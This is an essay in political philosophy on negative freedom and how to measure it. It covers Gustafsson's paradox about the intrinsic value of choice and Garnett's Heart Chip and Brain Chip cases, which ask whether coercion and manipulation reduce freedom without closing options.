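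Dworkin and Kymlicka therefore disagree with Carter about combinations that contain nothing anyone especially values. Suppose the police jail people until midnight for wearing yellow in the morning. The resident can no longer wear yellow and then go to work, or wear yellow and then visit her family. Dworkin and Kymlicka could say she has lost nothing important, though they might still object that the law is pointless or insulting. Carter thinks the loss of freedom is itself a reason against the law. He calls freedom *non-specifically* valuable, meaning that we have reasons to value it beyond our reasons for wanting to do particular things. Money is also valuable in this way, since people reasonably want more of it before they know what they will buy.

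Cote sets out four of Carter's arguments. The first is that a newly released prisoner rejoices at being free to do things in general, without necessarily having anything particular in mind. The second is that people's aims change, so they have reason to keep open options they don't want now. The third is that liberals want the state to be neutral between ideas of a good life, and a neutral state can't easily say which options are worthless. The fourth is that autonomy involves taking risks, making compromises and admitting mistakes, which people can do in pursuit of almost any aim.

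Kymlicka could reply to the first argument that the prisoner is glad to regain a great many valuable freedoms at once. The argument from changing aims is harder to answer, because it applies even if the resident doesn't value yellow clothes today. She may want to wear them next year, or they may become the badge of a political party. But this argument makes the value of freedom depend on what she might later want to do with it. Carter accepts this, since something can be non-specifically valuable and still be valuable only as a means.

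*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) considers a case that seems to support a stronger claim. Vasilij and Rose both live happily as Communists in the 1970s, he under the dictatorship in Moscow and she in New York. Each does the one thing they value, but Rose could have done many other things. If her life is better than his, and if those other options are worthless in themselves, the difference seems to come from freedom alone.

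But Pellegrino argues that if freedom has value apart from the options it contains, a large enough set of worthless options must be better than a small set containing a valuable one. Pellegrino calls this the "Liberal Repugnant Conclusion". This conclusion doesn't follow if each additional worthless option adds less value than the one before, because the total may then never reach the value of a single good option. Cote's point about amounts allows for this. Carter and Kramer would still have to say how quickly the additions shrink, which they can't determine just by counting options.

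Pellegrino's own view is that freedom enables other things to have value but adds none itself. An example that Sen uses for a different purpose illustrates this. Two people go without food, one because she has none and the other because her religion tells her to fast. Only the second is fasting, because only she could have eaten. On Pellegrino's view, the option of eating gives her act its value even though she never takes it. Likewise, the resident's pamphlet in praise of the mayor is worth less if she would go to jail for criticizing the mayor. Closing one course of action can then reduce the value of another that stays open, which is a reason to care about combinations that a person would never have chosen.

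### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice can't be valuable for its own sake, because if it were, five conditions would hold that can't all be true:

1. If one can rationally prefer x to y and can also rationally prefer y to x, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
2. Adding options that are clearly worse than one already available doesn't improve the freedom of choice on offer.
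3. Adding options never makes it worse.
4. No set with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another such set.
5. "At least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive.

Gustafsson's example is insurance. A person can rationally prefer either to buy it or to save the money and go without, but getting it free is better than both. The second and third conditions imply that {free} offers freedom of choice exactly as good as {free, buy, skip} does. The third implies that {free, buy, skip} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, and the first implies that {buy, skip} is better than {buy}. Transitivity then makes {free} better than {buy}, which contradicts the fourth condition because both sets contain a single option. Gustafsson would give up the first condition, and with it the idea that freedom of choice has intrinsic value.

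Thomas Hurka instead rejects the second condition, because a person who has ten options rather than only the best one can say no to nine. Gustafsson responds with the example of an employee whose boss lets her cut her own salary to any lower figure. She can now turn down a great many salaries, but it is hard to see what is good about that. He also argues more generally that inferior options add nothing to freedom of choice. If someone who can get free insurance is offered two more free policies that differ from the first in no way that matters, her freedom of choice doesn't improve. Making the two new policies worse, so that one costs money and the other provides no cover, can't improve it either.

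Anyone who thinks that the option of a red car adds nothing to the option of a blue one will find it hard to reject the first step of this argument. Pattanaik and Xu's rule conflicts with that step, because it implies that every additional option increases freedom. A defender of counting can say that the *amount* of freedom rises but its value doesn't, which Gustafsson allows. If she says that the value rises too, she has to agree with Hurka, as many of the people who preferred the insurance plan with the terrible hospital seem to.

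Sen would reject the fourth condition. He compares being ordered to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, which he would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. Both orders leave him one option, but he thinks he is less unfree in the first case. Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves any choice, so whatever makes the first better can't be freedom of *choice*. Kramer denies that any option set has only one option, because a person can always refrain from acting. Gustafsson avoids this objection by letting an option set include outcomes that are forced on someone.

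Jones and Sugden found a similar paradox in 1982, using an example that resembles a threat. Guards stop locking the prisoners' cells at night, but they will shoot anyone who comes out. A prisoner who had only one option now has two, to stay or to leave and be shot, so by a simple count of options he is freer. If the second option is worth nothing, {stay} is as good as {stay, get shot}. But adding the option of staying to {get shot} looks like a great improvement. So {stay} is better than {get shot}, although neither offers a choice. Gustafsson thinks the paradox can be avoided in this earlier version by saying that the prisoner gains a better outcome but no better freedom of choice, which is why he changed the example.

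Jones and Sugden drew a different conclusion. They thought that people value option sets both for catering to many different preferences and for requiring significant choices. Free insurance caters to everybody, but choosing it requires no thought. Gustafsson replies that his conditions should still hold for the overall value of freedom of choice, which takes both reasons into account, but it is not clear why. The third condition is plausible if we care about catering to preferences, since a larger set always does this at least as well, and the fourth is plausible if we care about significant choices. Someone who cared about both could say that {free} is better than {buy} because it suits more people, even though neither set leaves anything to decide.

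If Gustafsson is right, the resident can't object to losing PWV, PW and PV on the grounds that choice is good in itself, though she may still want one of them tomorrow. The paradox also doesn't affect the comparison of five courses with eight, because a person can have less freedom whether or not freedom is valuable for its own sake.

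## Control that leaves the option set intact

All the losses counted so far occur because someone closes a course of action or is ready to close it. But people can also control others without closing any options. Garnett constructs two such cases, Heart Chip and Brain Chip, and argues that they involve a loss of negative freedom that no list of options can show.

### A threat that outlasts its device

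In Heart Chip, A has implanted a chip in B's heart and always carries a remote control that can make the chip kill her instantly. He uses this power to make her serve his every whim. After five years the chip fails, but neither of them knows, and they carry on as before for another five years.

While the chip works, A's threat removes combinations of actions from B's options, as any other genuine threat would. Suppose that without the threat B would have the same eight courses of action each day as the resident, and that A would press the button at noon if B published. B behaves the same way on a day in the fourth year as on a day in the sixth, but she has five courses on the first day, as under the threat of jail, and all eight on the second, when the chip no longer works.

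Garnett accepts that B has gained something, since what a person can do matters even if she doesn't know she can do it. But B still shines A's shoes to avoid instant death, so she acts under coercion as she did before. Anyone who thinks that only prevention reduces freedom has to say that the fault in the chip liberated her completely.

A defender of that view could insist that coercion requires prevention, so B is no longer coerced. Garnett replies that this reshapes the idea of coercion to suit the theory, and that the word doesn't matter anyway. B is subject to A's will throughout the ten years. If "coercion" applies only to the first five, we need another name for what she suffers in all ten.

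Carter (2007) had already conceded in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* that bluffs and threats that nobody can carry out are exceptions to his claim that threats reduce freedom. He thought these exceptions were trivial in politics because rulers want many people to obey for a long time, and they won't achieve this if they fail to carry out their sanctions.

Carter's answer is a good one for large populations. If each of a thousand subjects had a 1% chance of disobeying in a given year, somebody would almost certainly expose a bluff within the year. But a single victim with the same yearly chance of disobeying would have a 95% chance of obeying for five years and not discovering the bluff. The answer therefore does little to remove the difficulty about B.

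### Kathy and the unlocked shed

Perhaps B's ignorance removes the option of defying A. Kramer treats some ignorance as a constraint. On his view, someone who doesn't know the code for a combination lock is unfree to open it, to a degree that depends on how hard it would be to find out the code. If the code is hidden somewhere in her cell, her unfreedom depends on how likely she would be to find it if she looked.

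By this test B is free to defy A, since she would discover the fault by disobeying him once. In a similar case of Kramer's, Bob abducts Kathy and puts her in a shed but accidentally leaves the door unlocked. She could escape by turning the knob, but she believes the door is locked and never tries. Kramer says Kathy is free to leave and merely fails to exercise that freedom.

Carter explains such cases by distinguishing between knowing *how* to do something and knowing *that* one can do it. He asks whether other people's actions would make the person fail if she tried her best. Someone who had to key in 200 digits in the right order would almost certainly fail, while someone in an unlocked room would walk out. Some knowledge of facts counts as knowing how. A passenger may need to know her train's final destination, because otherwise she might board the wrong train. But a person doesn't need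 to know that an option exists in order to succeed if she tries it.

If the chip failed only on Sundays and B defied A on a random day, she would have one chance in seven of surviving. She would therefore need to know which day to choose. Her ignorance would resemble ignorance of a code, and Kramer could count it as a constraint. When the chip has failed permanently, she doesn't need to know which day to choose, because she would survive on any of them.

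Nobody in B's position would dare to test the chip, but Garnett argues that this doesn't make her ignorance very hard to overcome, because a dead chip can't kill her and testing it therefore carries no risk. She falsely believes that testing is risky, but she could correct that belief too by testing the chip. If we instead measured the risk by the probability of death that her evidence supports, which is close to 100%, a sufficiently convincing lie would remove an option as completely as a lock does, and Kathy would be unfree to leave an open shed.

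Garnett thinks a consistent defender of the pure negative view has to agree with Kramer about Kathy. Her belief keeps her in the shed only by removing her motivation to try the door, and on this view a lack of motivation is not a constraint. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, explain that their definition does not refer to preferences in describing either what a person might do or what could constrain her. For example, someone so virtuous that she would almost certainly never steal is still free to steal.

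### Changing what someone wants

In Brain Chip, A secretly implants a chip in B's brain that lets him alter her motivations. If she favours *x* over *y*, he can strengthen her desire for *y* or weaken her desire for *x* until she chooses *y*. He does this routinely, without threatening or obstructing her.

Most negative theorists agree that manipulation of this sort can reduce freedom. Garnett quotes Kristjánsson, who sees no morally relevant difference between locking a man out of a room and hypnotising him into staying away from it. Benn extended the point to advertising and to religious and political ritual. Carter wrote in 1999 that forcible hypnosis and brainwashing can greatly reduce freedom. Kramer agreed, and held that people who control someone's mind decide in advance that she will take certain paths, and so keep her from choosing others.

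Garnett argues that theorists who equate unfreedom with prevention aren't entitled to this conclusion. Someone who prefers apples to oranges can still choose an orange. If preferences were obstacles, everyone would always be prevented from doing anything except what they actually did. An abnormal implanted desire might make it physically impossible for B to choose *x*, and A would then have prevented her from choosing it. But Garnett's example doesn't require a desire that strong. Suppose B was 99% likely to do *x*, and the chip makes her 99% likely to do *y*. She is now as unlikely to do *x* as a very virtuous person is to steal, and by the same reasoning she is still free to do it.

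The chip has reduced the chance that B will do *x* from 99% to 1%, but not the chance that she would succeed if she tried. Only her chance of succeeding if she tried affects the count, as with the resident too frightened to publish.

B's new preference isn't a constraint just because A caused it. Many negative theorists count only constraints that come from other people, and they might disagree, but the source of something can't make it an obstacle. A breeze too light to hold anyone back isn't an obstacle, whether it comes from the weather or from somebody with a fan. A could also change B's preference by giving her good reasons to prefer *y*, and nobody thinks that rational persuasion prevents her from doing *x*.

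Another suggestion is that an implanted desire isn't really B's own, so it could constrain her true self. Garnett doubts that negative theorists would want a theory of the true self in their account of political freedom. He also points out that we can stipulate that B's new desire is as much her own as any other.

A defender of Carter and Kramer might reply instead that A is ready to intervene. If B started to do *x*, he could turn up the chip until she changed her mind. She would then have tried to do *x* and not done it because of A, so she may have been unfree to do *x* all along. This reply works if the chip can stop her while she is still trying her best, as the device in Schmidt's example stops a person from forming an intention. It is less convincing if the chip makes her lose interest. A friend who was ready to talk her out of *x* could have the same effect, but the friend's readiness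 wouldn't make her unfree to do it.

Carter draws much the same line in his 2007 article. Extreme brainwashing restricts freedom because it makes some actions impossible, for instance by giving a person a phobia, and a psychotherapist who cures the phobia makes her freer. Advertising and emotive propaganda change only what people are inclined to do, so they don't affect freedom. Carter follows the political scientist Mario Stoppino in using "power" only for influence that leaves someone able to act otherwise. In his terms, the 99% chip gives A power over B without reducing B's freedom to act.

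This position is consistent, but it surprisingly implies that A could decide almost everything B did for the rest of her life, and she would count as no less free to act than anyone else, provided that he never made the alternatives impossible. Carter also has to disagree with Benn about advertising, although both are negative theorists.

### Penalties that deter more than they prevent

Some ordinary penalties, like a futuristic chip, can control people while leaving their options nearly intact, because they are dreadful to undergo but prevent very little. Suppose that anyone in the resident's town who publishes a pamphlet receives an electric shock at noon, which causes a minute of agony and no injury. The resident can still complete all eight of her courses.

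The list shows a loss only if it includes something she could have done in that minute. Suppose she may also make one short telephone call at any of nineteen set times from noon onwards, or no call. She then has 8 × 20 = 160 courses. If she publishes, the shock stops her from calling at noon, which removes four courses, one for each way of combining work and visiting. Jail until midnight, without a telephone, would remove 79, leaving the 80 courses that don't include publishing and the one in which she publishes and does nothing else.

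In this example, a hundred residents have these same options, and all of them would publish if nothing happened to publishers. The table's figures for how many obey are invented, but some people would plausibly risk an afternoon in jail and not a minute of agony.

| What happens after publishing | Courses open, out of 160 | Residents who keep quiet, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 0 |
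| A minute of agony | 156 | 99 |
| A beating for a brother abroad | 160 | 99 |
| Jail until midnight | 81 | 60 |

The shock closes 2.5% of the courses but deters nearly everyone from calling. That percentage depends on how we describe the day. If noon were the only possible time for a call, there would be sixteen courses, and the shock would close a quarter of them. But under either description, jail closes more courses than the shock and deters fewer people.

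Adding "publish and feel no shock" to the list of options would not help much, because a harmless tingle would remove that option just as a minute of agony would. The residents keep quiet because of how much the shock would hurt, which the pure negative view does not count.

A threat to hurt a third party may remove none of the victim's options. If the resident's brother lived next door, a beating might stop the two of them from going for a walk together, so she would lose some combinations of actions. If he lives abroad and plays no part in anything she could do, she loses none. Carter accepts threats against third parties as another exception to his claim about threats, but he refers readers to Kramer's 2003 book for an attempt to show that they do affect the victim's options.

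Carter replies that legal systems very rarely use such penalties. People respond to them less predictably than to threats against themselves, it is hard to write a general law that specifies whom to hurt, and the injustice would cause resentment that governments want to avoid. But some regimes have used them. After the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944, the Nazis arrested relatives of the plotters. A theory of freedom should be able to describe such regimes, so the rarity of these penalties is only a partial answer. Carter could add that governments willing to punish people's families usually also restrict those people's options in many other ways.

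Carter's last exception is a penalty he calls "purely symbolic". If a priest persuades the resident that she will go to hell for publishing, she may obey him, but nobody in this world would stop her from doing anything. Carter is willing to say that she loses no freedom, because no other agent would inflict the punishment.

Expulsion from the church, however, can reduce the resident's options. Suppose her employer belongs to the same congregation and would dismiss her if the priest expelled her. Without her wages, she couldn't pay the bus fare to visit her family, and the driver would turn her away. The priest wouldn't physically stop her from going anywhere, but because all three are ready to act this way, she is unable from the start to publish and then take the bus to her family. Carter counts this as an indirect restriction of her freedom by the priest, even if she never publishes and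 none of them has to act.

### Is it a loss of freedom?

Garnett concludes that coercion is a second form of negative unfreedom, alongside prevention. He thinks a free person must have a wide range of actions that nobody prevents and must act without coercion. He cites Hayek, who thought it very important how many courses of action are open to a person. Hayek distinguished this from how far the person follows his own plans rather than responding to needs that others have created to make him do what they want. Coercion in this sense also differs from domination, because a coercer actually controls what the other person does. A master who never interferes with his slave may dominate her without coercing her.

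This conclusion fits B's situation well, but it makes part of a person's freedom depend on why she acts. Carter discusses a remark by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, that anyone was free to write what he liked as long as he wasn't afraid of the concentration camp. Carter replies that the frightened and the unafraid were equally free to write until they were arrested, but differed in how freely they kept quiet. According to Oppenheim, an action is unfree if a person performs it out of fear of a sanction. So someone who stayed silent from fear did so unfreely, but someone who had never wanted to criticise the government did not.

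The contented slave is therefore a problem for Garnett too. If B would gladly have shined A's shoes anyway, his threat isn't the reason she does it. While the chip works, we can still call her unfree because he has closed many of her options. After it fails, he no longer prevents her from doing anything, and it is doubtful that he coerces her. Garnett could accept this result, since he treats coercion as a fact about what people actually do. But he would then have to allow that someone could escape this form of unfreedom by coming to like what her controller wants, unless the controller caused the change.

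Garnett also needs to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. He says that only manipulation subjects someone to a foreign will, and admits that this idea is tricky to explain. He also doesn't offer a way to combine the two kinds of unfreedom into one total. We can say that B gained three courses of action each day when the chip failed and that she continued to act under coercion, but we can't say how many courses of action the coercion is equivalent to.

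Carter's alternative is that B acts unfreely and A treats her badly, but she has lost none of her freedom to act. This fits what Kathy might say if she learned about the door, "I could have left at any time." It fits less well with her likely complaint that Bob kept her in the shed. Carter can interpret that complaint as being about deception and intimidation, which are serious wrongs whether or not they reduce anyone's freedom.

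Carter and Garnett disagree less than they first appear to. Carter (2007) accepts that people may also be called free in another sense, according to how freely they act. He leaves that sense out of his measure, while Garnett wants it to count when we judge how free a person is politically. Carter's *Freedom Without Trimmings* (2022), in the same volume as Garnett's article, again defends an "austere" conception of freedom that involves no evaluation, though its target is Kramer's method of measurement. Kramer replies to the contributors at the end of the volume.

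The remaining possibility is to broaden what counts as a constraint. Garnett did this in his 2007 article, favouring accounts on which a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Ignorance and physical incompetence then limit liberty whether or not other people caused them. But this doesn't help with either chip. B would survive if she tried to defy A after the first chip failed, and she could do *x* if she tried despite the second. Similarly, Kathy would get out of the shed if she tried.

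We would have to go further and count fears, or desires that someone else has implanted, as constraints. Those who say that a threat makes an act ineligible already do something similar. They can call the shock a constraint because nobody could reasonably expect the resident to endure it, and they can say the same of defying A, given what B believes. But Brain Chip is still a problem for them, because *x* may be perfectly reasonable to choose, and B has only stopped wanting it.
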